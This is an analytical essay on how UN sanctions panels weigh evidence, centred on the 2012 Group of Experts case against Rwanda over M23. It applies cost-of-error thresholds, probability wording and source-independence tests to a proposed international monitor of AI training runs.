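UN sanctions panels choose their own standards of evidence. Kapoor cites one author who says these standards are close to a preponderance of the evidence. When a group of governments reviewed UN sanctions in 2015, several experts told them that a common method could make panels lose their flexibility and independence, because their mandates differ so much. Some governments complained about the standards of evidence in panels' reports.

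Two early panels applied very different standards. *Due Process of Law in the Fact-Finding Work* (Ricart, 2008) reports that the Angola panel of 2000 required direct evidence, confirmed by at least two other credible sources, before it named a political leader. Two years later, a panel on the plunder of natural resources in the Democratic Republic of the Congo wrote only that it had worked to "a reasonable standard of proof". It named about 160 people, companies and states, and recommended travel bans and financial restrictions on some of them. Uganda replied that the panel relied on hearsay.

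Enrico Carisch, a former UN sanctions investigator, made a different complaint about the South Sudan panel. In PassBlue's *Playing Fair With Sanctions*, he noted that the Security Council had told the panel to investigate arms trafficking although South Sudan was not under an arms embargo. (The Council imposed one in July 2018.) The panel regularly left this out of its methodology section, so readers had to guess how its arms expert decided which deals were illicit.

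Carisch's example comes from the panel's 2017 report, which described a Cairo company's possible attempt to sell armoured vehicles to South Sudan. Two unnamed sources said the supposed deal was really part of an embezzlement scheme. In the next paragraph, the expert wrote that Egypt's role in the conflict was "a frequent source of tension in the region". Carisch saw nothing in the report to justify moving from guesses about a private company to criticism of a government, and Egypt's diplomats were furious.

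The Council was to blame for the odd mandate, but the panel could have explained how it handled that mandate. A more basic problem is that the sentence about Egypt does not accuse it of any particular act, so no evidence could prove or disprove the sentence, and a higher standard of proof would not have fixed it. An AI monitor could make the same mistake by writing that a government's "role" in a suspicious data centre "raises concerns". Whenever the monitor names someone, it should state what it thinks they did and apply its standard of proof to that claim.

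Carisch also criticised the Yemen panel for calling Iran non-compliant one paragraph after writing that it had no evidence yet of who supplied the missiles. The two statements are consistent under a duty to prevent, which a state can breach without supplying the missiles itself. But he is right that nobody had defined the "necessary measures" Iran was supposed to take, so it was unclear what the panel had to prove.

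### A threshold based on the costs of error

A monitor can work out its own standard of proof, rather than borrow one from a court, by weighing the harm its two possible mistakes would do. It might accuse a party that did nothing wrong, causing harm C1, or miss a real breach, causing harm C2. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the breach took place.

If the monitor states the finding, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C2. It should state the finding when doing so costs less:

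> (1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, which rearranges to p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a false accusation does four times as much harm as a missed breach, the threshold for a finding is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. A monitor that is 70% sure of a breach should therefore not make a finding, because the expected harm would be 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 if it made none. If a missed breach instead does four times as much harm as a false accusation, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. At 70%, the expected harm is then 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 with a finding and 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 without one, so the monitor should make the finding.

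The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so the monitor doesn't have to put a monetary value on either. The formula also matches some traditional legal standards. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the balance of probabilities standard. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, which is roughly what many lawyers mean by beyond reasonable doubt.

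Estimating C1 and C2 is the difficult part. C1 includes the sanctions and lost business that an innocent party suffers. It also includes damage to the monitor's credibility, since governments that catch it in one false finding will trust its true findings less. C2 is only the part of the breach's harm that a correct finding would have prevented, so it is close to zero if nobody would have acted on the finding.

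When C2 is large, the formula can also set the threshold so low that the monitor could declare that a laboratory broke its commitment while believing that it probably did not. At a threshold of 20%, for example, four out of five findings made at exactly 20% would be false. Undecided governments would soon notice and stop believing the monitor. A 20% chance of a serious breach may still justify action, such as asking questions or sending inspectors, but the monitor should not state a finding that it does not believe.

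### Why one body needs two thresholds

The harm a mistake does depends on what the monitor is about to do. Suppose it is deciding whether to open a confidential inquiry into a suspected undeclared training run. If the suspicion is wrong, an innocent company spends some weeks answering questions. If the monitor ignores a correct suspicion, it may never hear about the run again. The second mistake is much worse, so it is reasonable to set the probability of a violation needed to open an inquiry at 20% or lower.

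When the same monitor later considers naming the company in public, the threshold should rise to 80% or higher. The company could lose customers and face sanctions if it is named. Waiting would also do less harm than before, because the inquiry is already open and can continue.

Courts and investigators already require stronger evidence as a case advances. At the International Criminal Court, the prosecutor needs a reasonable basis to open an investigation. The judges need reasonable grounds to believe that a person committed a crime before they issue an arrest warrant, "substantial grounds" to send the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. A table that accompanies Carisch's article proposes something similar for sanctions panels. They would need credible initial information to start asking questions, and enough evidence to meet their own published standard before they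 held anyone responsible. They would also have to look for and report evidence that favours the accused.

The Angola panel acknowledged that its high threshold for naming people had let some important sanctions-breakers escape mention, but it kept the information and offered it to any successor. The Security Council then created a second body, which took up the leads that the panel had not investigated. An AI monitor should likewise keep its unproven cases, because a tip about a data centre that is 30% likely to be true today may be 85% likely after a second source supports it.

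Another way to grade findings is to separate the facts from the question of breach. The OPCW's investigators establish who did what, but they cannot make a final finding that a state broke the Chemical Weapons Convention. The organisation's member states decide that. This keeps the investigators out of some legal disputes, but it lets governments accept the facts without concluding that a violation occurred.

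### Does grave risk call for more proof or less?

A common argument for holding AI findings to a high standard is that secretly training a banned model would be a very serious act for a state, and falsely accusing a state of a serious act does great harm. The accuser should be more certain when a false accusation would do more harm. The ICJ and the anti-doping rules both require more certainty as the charge becomes more serious.

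The same stakes can also be used to argue for a lower standard of proof. A banned model could contribute to a catastrophe, and if the monitor misses the training run, nobody will stop it. On this view, the more harm a missed breach would do, the less certainty the monitor should require.

Both arguments are right about how the harm of a mistake affects the threshold. The threshold rises with C1, the harm of a false finding, and falls with C2, the harm of a missed violation. If high stakes made both mistakes ten times worse, the threshold would not change. The gravity of the alleged violation therefore can't settle the threshold without the arguments' other premises.

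Accusations about AI may not generally be grave enough to justify a high standard of proof. Some are, but many of the disputes of 2026 concerned things like a summary missing from a safety report. A large AI developer can easily afford California's fine for that, so a balance of probabilities may be enough in such a case.

The premise that a false accusation does great harm is most convincing for an agreement between rivals. If the monitor wrongly announced that China had broken a cap on training runs, the United States might drop the cap and start a larger run of its own. The false finding would then cause the kind of training run the agreement was supposed to prevent, so C1 could be as large as C2.

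If states seldom train banned models in secret, the monitor should start with a low estimate of p, and it will need stronger evidence to reach any given threshold. People sometimes also cite the rarity of serious violations to defend a high standard, but raising the threshold for that reason would count the same fact twice.

Some breaches could contribute to a catastrophe, and the case for a low standard of proof starts there. But most undeclared training runs would probably produce an ordinary model. If one in a thousand led to a disaster, the expected harm from missing a run would be a thousandth of the harm from the disaster. That could still be enormous, so the risk of catastrophe remains a reason for a low standard, though a weaker one than if most undeclared runs were dangerous.

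It is much less clear that a finding would stop the harm. The monitor can only report, and governments may choose not to act. A finding may also come too late, since anyone can copy a finished model in minutes.

The monitor usually has choices besides accusing someone or doing nothing, although both arguments also depend on there being only those two. The monitor can ask for an inspection, warn governments in confidence or recommend precautions that don't depend on who is guilty. Grave risk is a good reason to set a low threshold for these steps, but the damage from a false accusation is a good reason to set a high one for naming a violator.

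Suppose the monitor thinks there is a 40% chance that a dangerous run is under way, the state has refused an inspection, and the run will end in three weeks. A finding would probably be false, but silence could be disastrous. The monitor should give governments its estimate and its reasons, and let them decide what precautions a 40% chance justifies. If the estimate leaks, newspapers may well report it as an accusation, and the state would then suffer some of the harm of a false finding. The monitor should therefore use this option only for breaches that could do great damage very soon.

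### Putting probabilities into words

Governments can use an estimate only if they understand it, and ordinary words convey probability poorly. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office that produced the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

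Many organisations now define their terms for probability, but not always in the same way. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for probabilities of 55 to 80%, while the UN's climate panel uses it for anything above 66%. When the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that a building destroyed in Syria was "very likely" a nuclear reactor, a reader could not tell from the phrase alone whether it meant 80% or 95%.

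"Cannot exclude" is worse because it applies to almost any claim. A monitor cannot exclude that a laboratory secretly trained a model last week, or that a rival planted the rumour that it did. If the monitor uses the phrase about a named company, many readers will take it as a hint of guilt. "Found no evidence" can wrongly suggest innocence, since the monitor could say it after a thorough search or after no search at all.

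The monitor should publish a scale before its first case and print the number beside the word each time. This version uses the illustrative thresholds of 20% and 80%:

| Wording | Probability of a breach | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| "cannot exclude" | below 20% | keeps the allegation on file and names nobody |
| "possible" | 20 to 50% | opens a confidential inquiry |
| "likely" | 50 to 80% | puts the case to the accused and keeps investigating |
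| "very likely" | 80 to 95% | names the violator and gives the probability |
| "almost certain" | above 95% | names the violator without qualification |

For an accusation that could bring sanctions or end a treaty, the monitor might apply Blackstone's ratio and wait until a violation is at least 91% likely. It should also report how much evidence supports its estimate, because an estimate of 60% is more likely to change greatly if it rests on a single leaked file than if it rests on months of measurements.

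Percentages will make the monitor's confidence in a finding look more exact than it is, since two careful investigators could reasonably put the same case at 75% and 85%. But they could also disagree about what "likely" means without realizing it. Percentages let outsiders check the monitor's record. If about nine in ten of the findings it puts at 90% turn out to be true, its estimates deserve trust.

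Each part of a finding needs its own estimate. The monitor might be 95% sure that a training run exceeded the limit, but only 60% sure that the suspected company rented the chips used for it. The probability that the company broke the limit cannot be higher than 60%, however good the evidence about the run. On the scale above, the monitor could report that an illegal run took place, but it could not yet name the company.

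## Corroboration and the UN report on Rwanda and the M23

A monitor that thinks a breach is 30% likely will usually want a second source before it does anything public. Corroboration is support for a claim from another source that does not depend on the first, and investigators often struggle to prove that independence. In 2012 a UN panel of experts accused Rwanda of sending troops and weapons to a rebel movement in the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo. The panel had spoken to more than 80 deserters. Rwanda answered that the Congolese authorities had fabricated the case against it. If that were true, the deserters' accounts would not be independent, and together they would be little better as evidence than a single account.

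### The UN's standards of 2006

By 2012 such panels had some written guidance. The Security Council had set up a working group on sanctions in 2000, under pressure from its elected members. According to Security Council Report's *Sanctions Implementation* (2007), the working group failed to reach consensus for more than five years, mainly because of disagreements with permanent members.

In 2006 the working group finally agreed on a report, S/2006/997, which covers the methods of expert groups in paragraphs 17 to 32. Under the report, experts should rely on verified documents and, where possible, their own observations. Their other sources should be independent and verifiable, and the experts should state their methods. The report also covers confidentiality and the right of reply.

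The standards are advisory. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1732* (2006) took note of the report "with interest" and asked the Council's committees to do the same. The working group did not specify how many sources were enough, so each panel had to decide for itself.

Hege, Alusala and colleagues (2012) explain in *Final report of the Group of Experts* that the panel for Congo, called the Group of Experts, looked first for authentic documents and on-site observation. Where it could get neither, it required at least three sources that it judged credible and independent of one another. In the cases against Rwanda and Uganda, it required at least five such sources before naming an individual.

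A later UN Group of Experts kept the three-source rule. It explained in its *Final report* (2014) that it relied heavily on eyewitnesses because few documents from Congo's wars give definitive proof of arms transfers, recruitment or command responsibility.

Anyone can check whether an investigator has three sources. But three soldiers who rode in the same truck would also count as three sources, so the rule protects the accused only if investigators insist that the sources be independent.

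### The case against Rwanda

M23 takes its name from 23 March 2009, when an earlier rebel group, the CNDP, made peace with Congo's government. The CNDP's fighters joined the national army, but some mutinied in spring 2012. Col. Sultani Makenga deserted on 4 May and created M23 with other former CNDP officers. Rwanda borders the area where they fought and had backed armed groups there before. It also sees a threat to its security in the FDLR, a militia in eastern Congo whose founders included leaders of the 1994 genocide of Rwanda's Tutsi. The UN arms embargo applied to every armed group in Congo, so Rwanda would break it by giving M23 weapons or soldiers.

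The Group had six members, most of whom had worked on the region for more than five years, as Congo Research Group pointed out when Rwanda began to attack their methods. They presented their findings to the Council's sanctions committee on 13 June and submitted them on 26 June as an addendum to an earlier report. By then they had interviewed over 80 deserters from the mutiny and from armed groups, 31 of them Rwandan. They re-interviewed many of them with a different interviewer or in another language to look for inaccuracies. They also collected photographs of weapons and uniforms, internal documents and intercepted radio messages.

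The Group sorted the alleged violations into seven categories, such as recruiting for M23 inside Rwanda, supplying ammunition, and sending Rwandan units into Congo. It did this partly so that one wrong detail could not discredit a whole category, and it wrote that it could retract one or two elements from each and still have enough evidence for all seven. This is a good defence against scattered mistakes, but it would not help if the same fault ran through all of the testimony, for example if one government had coached the witnesses.

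### Makenga's men and the road to Gasizi

One claim shows what the corroboration consisted of. When Makenga deserted, some of his men and many of his weapons were at his home in Bukavu, at the southern end of Lake Kivu. M23 soon appeared at Runyoni, well north of the lake. The Group concluded that the men took the weapons across the lake into Rwanda by boat, that Rwandan army trucks carried them north to Gasizi, near the border, and that the men then crossed back into Congo to start the rebellion.

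The core of the account came from former combatants who had made the journey. Three of them told the Group that Makenga had rented civilian boats, that the men kept the motors off to avoid attention, and that Rwandan civilians were paid to row. Rwanda objected that its army's inflatable boats could not carry 60 people, but the Group had never said that the boats belonged to the army.

Local people near the border told the Group that army trucks arrived that same day and that troops and weapons crossed into Congo as they watched. Rwanda asked how a bystander could connect soldiers in Rwandan uniform, getting out of Rwandan trucks on Rwandan soil, with a Congolese colonel. The objection was fair, because a bystander probably couldn't. Local people could confirm that trucks arrived and armed men crossed the border, but only the former combatants could say whose men they were.

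The Group relied on Congolese intelligence officers, border officials and local leaders for its account of another party of Makenga's men, who crossed into Rwanda north of Goma. The intelligence officers reported boot tracks, which were easy to see because the soldiers had walked through bean fields.

The Group also named a Rwandan general, Emmanuel Ruvusha, who commanded the army division on that part of the border. M23 collaborators and politicians from North Kivu said that he met Makenga in the Rwandan town of Gisenyi on 4 May. Three eyewitnesses reported seeing the two men together at a Rwandan army base the next day. Rwanda replied that Ruvusha had begun two weeks' leave on 30 April. The Group thought it highly unlikely that he had left his post at such a tense time, but this was a guess about his behaviour, and the eyewitness accounts were stronger evidence against Rwanda's claim.

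The Group did not make clear whether the three eyewitnesses at the base were the same three soldiers who described the boats. If they were, a reader who adds up the witnesses will count them twice.

The Group also argued by elimination. It wrote that the Congolese army watched the roads north so closely that Makenga's men could not have travelled through Congo, and that the Congolese navy did nothing about smugglers' boats on the lake. Both statements may be true, but the claim about the roads probably came from the Congolese army, which would have been reluctant to admit that a mutineer's weapons had passed its checkpoints.

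### What makes two sources independent

Hege and colleagues required independent sources but did not define independence. For a monitor, two sources should count as independent on a given point only if they pass three tests:

1. Origin: neither got its information from the other, or from a third source that both rely on.
2. Access: each had its own way of learning the fact, and the investigator could reach each of them without going through the same gatekeeper.
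3. Interest: no single party both gains from the claim and has power over the two sources.

The tests apply separately to each point a witness reports. A soldier and a villager may be independent sources on whether trucks arrived, but the villager may know who was in them only because the soldier told him.

| Source for Makenga's movements | Origin | Access | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former combatants | took part, but travelled together | many in Congolese or UN hands | may want good treatment |
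| Local people near the border | saw trucks and a crossing | lived there | none obvious |
| Congolese intelligence officers | saw tracks afterwards | Congo's own services | their government gains if Rwanda is blamed |
| M23 collaborators and politicians | may have heard it from others | spoke to the Group | mixed |

By this count the journey through Rwanda just about meets the three-source rule. The former combatants and the local people are the strongest pair, since they saw different parts of the journey from different places. The intelligence officers add less, and any Congolese border official who agreed with them would add almost nothing, because they all answered to the same government. The five sources needed to name Ruvusha are harder to find. An outsider cannot tell how many of the politicians and collaborators had seen him and how many were repeating what others had told them.

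A source's interest can also make its statement more credible, when the statement hurts its own side. Rwandan soldiers told the Group that men of the 305th brigade had supported M23. Rwanda's chief of staff, Gen. Charles Kayonga, then confirmed a detail of their account, that the brigade had been at Kinigi, a base near the border, in July 2012. He did not admit that it had crossed into Congo, but Congo is very unlikely to have coached him on the detail he confirmed.

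Three witnesses strengthen a claim much more if they are independent. Suppose a monitor thinks a claim is 20% likely, so the odds are 1 to 4. Each witness would certainly tell the story if it were true, and would tell it one time in three if it were false. One witness therefore triples the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. Three independent witnesses multiply the original odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, to 27 to 4, or 87%. If two of the three are only repeating what the third told them, the probability stays at 43%.

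Now suppose that, if the story is false, there is a 10% chance that somebody coached all the witnesses. The probability that all three tell it falsely is then:

> 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)³ ≈ 0.133

Their agreement multiplies the odds by 1 / 0.133, or 7.5, which raises the claim's probability to only 65%. More witnesses of the same kind add little. However many there are, there is at least a 10% chance that they would all tell the same story if it were false, so their agreement can't raise the odds more than tenfold or the probability above about 71%. An investigator who has 80 such witnesses should therefore look for evidence on whether they were coached, rather than for another witness. If good evidence against coaching reduces the 10% to 1%, the maximum probability rises to 96%.

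### Circular reporting

Circular reporting happens when one original source looks like several because others repeat it. In 2001 and 2002, American intelligence received several reports that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger. They all came from one foreign service, which had based them on a set of documents. In March 2003, nuclear inspectors showed that the documents were forged.

A passage in the Group's final report could have the same problem. Hege and colleagues write that Southern African, European, Ugandan and Burundian intelligence agents also confirmed their findings on Rwanda, but they do not say how the agents knew. A European service may have had its own intercepts, or it may have heard the story from Congolese colleagues or read the Group's addendum, which had been public since June. The Ugandans also had a motive to blame Rwanda, because the same report accuses Ugandan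 officials of helping M23. Rwanda used the same tactic against Uganda that October, when its lawyers wrote to the committee about support for M23 from Ugandan territory.

The number of investigations supporting a claim can grow without any new witnesses. Eleven Rwandan recruits told the Group that Rwandan security forces had been involved in their recruitment. The UN peacekeeping mission had the same men in its camps and later tried to send them home, and a regional body called the Joint Verification Mechanism also interviewed them. If all three bodies had published a report on the recruits, a newspaper could have cited three investigations that all rested on the same eleven men.

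Shared staff can have a similar effect. *Violence for Sale* (Behalal 2026), a report for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, calls M23 "an extension of Rwandan influence". Behalal thanks Ruben de Koning, among others, for technical support, data collection and strategic input, and a Ruben de Koning also signed the Group's 2012 report. This isn't improper, and Behalal may have plenty of new evidence. But readers can't tell whether his agreement with the 2012 Group is an independent check until they have seen where that evidence comes from.

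A monitor can protect itself by tracing each claim to the person or instrument that first recorded it and counting only those original sources. Governments often refuse to say where their intelligence comes from. When they do, the monitor can use the intelligence as a lead but should not count it as a source.

### Rwanda's rebuttal

Rwanda sent a detailed written rebuttal in July 2012. President Paul Kagame called the addendum "rubbish", and the head of the Rwandan delegation told the Group that its work was "trash". The Group changed none of its findings and answered the rebuttal point by point in an annex to the final report, which the UN published in November.

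Rwanda complained that it had never had a right of reply, but the Group listed its attempts to give it one. Rwanda called off a visit planned for March. In April two of the experts travelled three hours to Kigali and waited another five for a meeting with the defence minister, Gen. James Kabarebe, which never took place. On an official visit in May, the experts had only one half-hour conversation, in which they asked about support for M23 and the officials noted their questions. On 25 June, a day before the Group submitted the addendum, its coordinator, Steve Hege, met the foreign minister in New York for two hours. She and her colleagues listened to the findings and asked nothing, and she then told a press conference that Rwanda had had no chance to look at the allegations.

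The Group clearly tried, but an oral briefing one day before the deadline gave Rwanda little time to answer detailed charges against named generals, and Rwanda was entitled to say so. The Group did better afterwards. It spent three days in Kigali in July hearing Rwanda's case, and it published its answers with a link to the full rebuttal. By the Group's count, Rwanda then refused five times to meet it again.

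Rwanda's more serious allegation was that Congo's army and intelligence services had fabricated the evidence. It said captured fighters would say anything to please their captors. The Group replied that nobody could have scripted more than 80 interviews across three provinces, along with the accounts of villagers, politicians, serving Rwandan officers and active members of M23. It had interviewed the fighters without Congolese officials in the room, and most had been reluctant to talk about Rwanda at first.

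These answers make it very unlikely that the prisoners were following a detailed script. They are weaker evidence against milder problems, such as prisoners guessing what a foreign investigator hopes to hear. A witness who is reluctant at first may be honest, but may also be working out what to say.

The Group's best argument was that coaching witnesses to accuse Rwanda before 7 June would have defeated the Congolese government's own policy. By the Group's account, the government still hoped until then to settle the matter quietly with Rwanda, and senior officials had told the intelligence services not to mention Rwanda to the Group and had blocked its access to important witnesses. Evidence of this sort brings the 10% in the example above down towards 1%. The argument applies to most of the work behind the addendum, but not to the interviews after 7 June, and a Congolese officer who disliked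 the policy could have had his own reasons to talk.

The Group's evidence about ammunition was weaker. It had found that Makenga left behind more than 500 rounds for a 75 mm cannon, a type that did not appear in the Congolese army's records, and used them to challenge Rwanda's claim that M23 got its ammunition from Congolese stocks. Rwanda said it had never bought such rounds, but had seized some from the previous government in 1994 and destroyed them in 2008. When the experts asked to see the remains, Rwandan officers showed them heaps of dismantled rifles and said the rounds were at the bottom. The experts did not believe this, because the only safe way they knew to destroy such rounds was to blow them up in open country, and the barracks was less than a kilometre from Kigali's airport.

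Rwanda's explanation was poor, but that doesn't show that the rounds came from Rwanda. The Group asked a regional arms-control centre in Nairobi, whose records of destroyed Rwandan weapons listed only small arms and light weapons, but a centre that deals with small arms might well have no record of cannon rounds. Rwanda also pointed to the Group's own earlier reports, which recorded that CNDP rebels had looted one 75 mm cannon from the Congolese army in 2008 and handed in six more in 2009. The Group answered that the guns might be in private caches but that official records showed no ammunition for them. However, the same report describes criminal networks in the Congolese army selling small amounts of ammunition to the FDLR, so the army's records may not show everything its officers could obtain. The case for Rwandan supplies depended on the fighters who said they had carried the boxes,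 and it would have been little weaker without the cannon rounds.

Rwanda also disputed the radio intercepts, arguing that its army used digital radios which the Congolese could not have overheard. The Group replied that Rwandan officers also talked to M23 on ordinary commercial radios, and that former officers had recognised code names and call signs. However, the Congolese army had made the intercepts, so they needed checking as much as any Congolese witness's testimony did.

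The experts had also seen contact between M23 and the Rwandan army themselves, which was better evidence. After bandits attacked their vehicles in rebel territory, they asked an M23 commander for an escort. He radioed for help, and Rwandan special forces arrived. Those troops were in Congo legally, under an agreement between the Rwandan and Congolese armies, but they were not supposed to answer calls from rebels. But the Group reported the episode carelessly. A footnote mentions a "digital radio" and the annex mentions "a commercial radio", in what looks like the same incident. The discrepancy matters because Rwanda was disputing the type of radio.

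Finally, Rwanda accused Hege of denying the genocide and sympathising with the FDLR. It cited an unpublished discussion paper that listed him as the contact person. The Group replied that the paper was about the difficulty of disarming the FDLR, and that the Group had helped German prosecutors in the trial of two FDLR leaders.

On 12 September, Hege interviewed a former FDLR officer in a UN camp in Goma, with other UN officials present. The man said he had met Steve Hege several times, and that Hege had given the FDLR weapons and told it to blow up bridges in Rwanda. He did not recognise Hege as his interviewer. After learning who Hege was, he eventually said that representatives of the Rwandan presidency had spent two months preparing him to tell the story at a press conference. Hege had an obvious interest in this account of the interview, but the other officials could check it.

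The incident does not prove that Hege was impartial. An investigator's bias can affect a whole case because the same few people interview every witness, so the best protection is for someone else to repeat the work.

### What governments did with the finding

Several donors withheld aid to Rwanda within weeks. In July 2012 the United States cut $200,000 of military aid, the Netherlands suspended €5 million and Germany suspended €21 million. Britain held back £16 million, paid half of it in September, and withheld a further £21 million in November after M23 captured Goma. The cuts show that these governments believed the accusation, but they are further evidence for it only if the governments had intelligence of their own.

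Other states were less troubled. On 18 October 2012, six days after the Group submitted its final report, the UN General Assembly elected Rwanda to the Security Council for 2013 and 2014. That gave Rwanda a seat on the committee that received the Group's reports. The committee decides by consensus, so Rwanda could block sanctions on its own officials. In November 2012, the Council condemned outside support for M23 without saying who provided it.

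M23 collapsed a year later, after foreign pressure on Rwanda and an attack by Congolese troops and a new UN combat brigade. The collapse fits the Group's finding, since a rebel force that loses its sponsor might well collapse, but the new brigade could also explain the defeat.

### The finding since 2021

M23 took up arms again at the end of 2021, and later teams of experts reached similar conclusions. Reuters' *U.N. experts say Rwanda has intervened militarily in eastern Congo* (2022) quotes the Group as saying it had "solid evidence" that Rwandan troops had operated in Congo since November 2021. In 2024 the experts went further, writing that the Rwandan army's "de facto control and direction" over M23's operations made Rwanda liable for M23's actions (quoted in Arab News).

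In January 2025 M23 captured Goma again. A week before the attack, Rwandan officials told the Group in confidence that Kagame had decided to take the city, according to *Rwandan army had 'critical' role in DR Congo offensive* (2025). In February the Council called on the Rwandan army by name to stop supporting M23 and leave Congo. In July, *Final report of the Group of Experts* (De Groof, Ndour and colleagues, 2025) attributed the year's territorial gains to M23 and the Rwandan army together. The Group also described Rwandan training for M23's recruits, according to Reuters' *Rwanda exercises command and control over M23 rebels, say UN experts* (2025). AFP's *UN experts accuse Rwandan army of 'summary executions' in DR Congo* (2025) covered the next report in December, days after the presidents of Congo and Rwanda signed a peace deal in Washington. That report accuses Rwanda's army and M23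 of executions and mass displacement.

The Group sent its 2026 report to the president of the Council on 30 June (*L'ONU décrit l'AFC/M23 comme un mouvement politico-militaire aux ambitions politiques*, allAfrica, 2026). According to *UN Reports Growing M23 Force* (2026), the experts found that M23 had about 30,000 fighters and that its recent troop movements were only repositioning. Newsday reported that they also accused Congo's army of still working with the FDLR, which the government had promised to stop. In *UN experts report widespread peace deal violations in eastern Congo*, Mcmakin (2026) summarised the report as finding that every party was breaking the peace terms.

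Rwanda still denies backing M23 militarily and says that it keeps only "defensive measures" against the FDLR. Its objections have hardly changed since its 2012 rebuttal, which dismissed the evidence as hearsay and anonymous testimony. *Why fix DR Congo*, a piece in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, makes the same complaint about a later report. The experts could weaken this complaint by publishing more about how each source got its information, even when they have to withhold the source's name.

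The later reports are a fairly good answer to the charge that Hege, the 2012 coordinator, was biased. None of the six experts behind the 2025 report had signed the 2012 one, so his views cannot explain why the reports agree. A wish to please Congo cannot easily explain it either, because the later reports also accuse Congo's army. But the teams share an institution and a method, rely on some of the same kinds of witness, and investigated different events. The presence of Rwandan troops in Congo in 2025 makes it more plausible that Rwandan trucks drove to Gasizi in 2012, but nobody has produced a new witness to that journey.

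### Counting sources inside one AI laboratory

A monitor investigating an AI laboratory would face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it receives a tip that the laboratory carried out an undeclared training run. The laboratory denies this and offers the logs of its computing cluster, signed statements from six engineers, and a certificate from two senior managers. According to all of these, the chips were being used to answer customers' questions.

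Most of these nine apparent sources probably have one origin, because the managers probably asked the engineers, and the engineers probably looked at a dashboard that draws its figures from the logs. The laboratory also chose which logs to hand over and who would speak. All of these people could lose money or their jobs if the monitor finds a breach. The monitor should count the whole package as one source, though its contents may be true.

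The count changes if the engineers accuse the laboratory. They would then be speaking against their employer's interest, so their shared employer is no longer a reason to discount them. They could still share an origin if they all learned of the run from the same message in a staff chat, so the monitor should ask each one what they personally did or saw. An engineer who started the run, a colleague who lost her usual share of the chips that week, and an accountant who queried the electricity bill would be three sources with different origins. If all three were suing the company together, the monitor would again have to consider their shared interest.

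Firms outside the laboratory can help, but some are not fully independent of it. The company that rents out the chips may also be one of the laboratory's largest investors, as Microsoft is for OpenAI. Governments may also rely on the same evidence. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share much of their intercepted intelligence, so warnings from all five about a Chinese data centre might come from one intercepted call.

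The July attack on Hugging Face is a good example of real corroboration. Hugging Face recorded the intrusion on its own servers, and OpenAI used separate records, which it controlled, to link the intrusion to a test. OpenAI also had strong reason to want a different answer. A monitor could have relied on the two companies' agreement even if it trusted neither very much.

AI also makes false corroboration easier to produce. Someone who wants to frame a laboratory can have a language model write accounts from ten supposed former employees, each in a different style and with plausible technical detail. Before counting any account, the monitor should meet the informant and confirm their employment from a record they did not supply. It should be just as strict about its own tools. If it uses three copies of the same model to judge whether a log looks genuine, the copies are likely to make the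 same mistakes, so their agreement should count as about one answer.

A corroboration rule for the monitor could read as follows:

Each element of a finding needs at least three sources with separate origins. At least one source must be outside the control of both the accused and the accuser. Sources whose origins the monitor cannot trace do not count towards the three.

The requirement for an outside source would be hard to meet at a secretive laboratory, where nearly everyone who knows about a training run works for the company or the government behind it. An exception for insiders who testify against their own side would help, but it would also tempt a rival government to recruit or invent such witnesses. It is safer to keep the requirement and let the monitor report a lower probability, such as "likely" instead of "very likely", when its only sources are insiders.

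## Findings that rest on a single source

A monitor that wants three independent sources will often have only one, such as an engineer with a grudge, a leaked file, or a government that won't explain how it knows. A finding rests on a single source if it would fail without the information from one person, document or government. Readers can allow for that weakness if they know about it, but circular reporting can hide it by making several reports that repeat the same source look independent. An investigator can check for this by setting aside each original source in turn, along with every report that relies on it, and seeing whether the remaining evidence still supports the finding.

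### The 720 Somali fighters

In 2006 a UN panel damaged a long report by including one claim that almost nobody believed. The panel, the Monitoring Group on Somalia, monitored the country's arms embargo. It accused ten states and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah of sending arms, troops or other military aid to the two sides in Somalia's conflict, a weak transitional government and the Islamic Courts Union, which controlled much of the country. *Accuracy of New UN Report on Somalia Doubtful* (McGregor, 2006) lists the accused states, including Ethiopia, Eritrea, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

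The group also wrote that in mid-July the Courts "sent approximately a 720-person strong military force to Lebanon" to fight beside Hezbollah against Israel, according to NBC News' *U.N.: Missing weapons in Somalia pose risk*. It said a Somali commander had picked the men himself, partly for their combat experience, and that Hezbollah had sent arms in return. The group stated this as fact, but Hiiraan Online's *U.N. Says Somalis Helped Hezbollah Fighters* noted that it was unclear where the information came from. Outsiders could not tell whether the group had one informant, several, or several who had heard the same rumour.

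Specialists on the region immediately doubted the claim. Hiiraan Online's *Somalis and Hezbollah* quotes Ted Dagne of the Congressional Research Service, who said it would be "hard not to notice a black man fighting in Lebanon". McGregor points out that Israeli forces did not report seeing, capturing or killing any Africans, and that UN observers and journalists in Lebanon did not mention any. Some critics also objected that Hezbollah is Shia and the Somalis were Sunni, but this objection is weaker because Hezbollah has long worked with Hamas, a Sunni movement.

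The lack of sightings is strong evidence against the claim because 720 foreign soldiers should have left traces. Suppose the claim looked 50% likely before anyone checked. If it were true, there might be one chance in twenty that nobody would report seeing a Somali during a month of war. If it were false, there would be none to see. The lack of reports then cuts the odds that the claim is true from even to 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. Israel would also have gained from announcing that it was fighting foreign volunteers. None of this rules out a much smaller party of Somalis, perhaps a few trainees whose number was exaggerated as the story spread.

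The claim about Lebanon drew attention away from the rest of the report, which described arms shipments in detail. AP's *UN Report Says 10 Nations Violating Arms Embargo* (2006) reported the experts' "deep skepticism" in its second paragraph. Critics also doubted a claim that Iran had traded arms for access to uranium mines. Uganda's defence minister dismissed the whole report as "trash", and Iran wrote to the UN to deny sending weapons.

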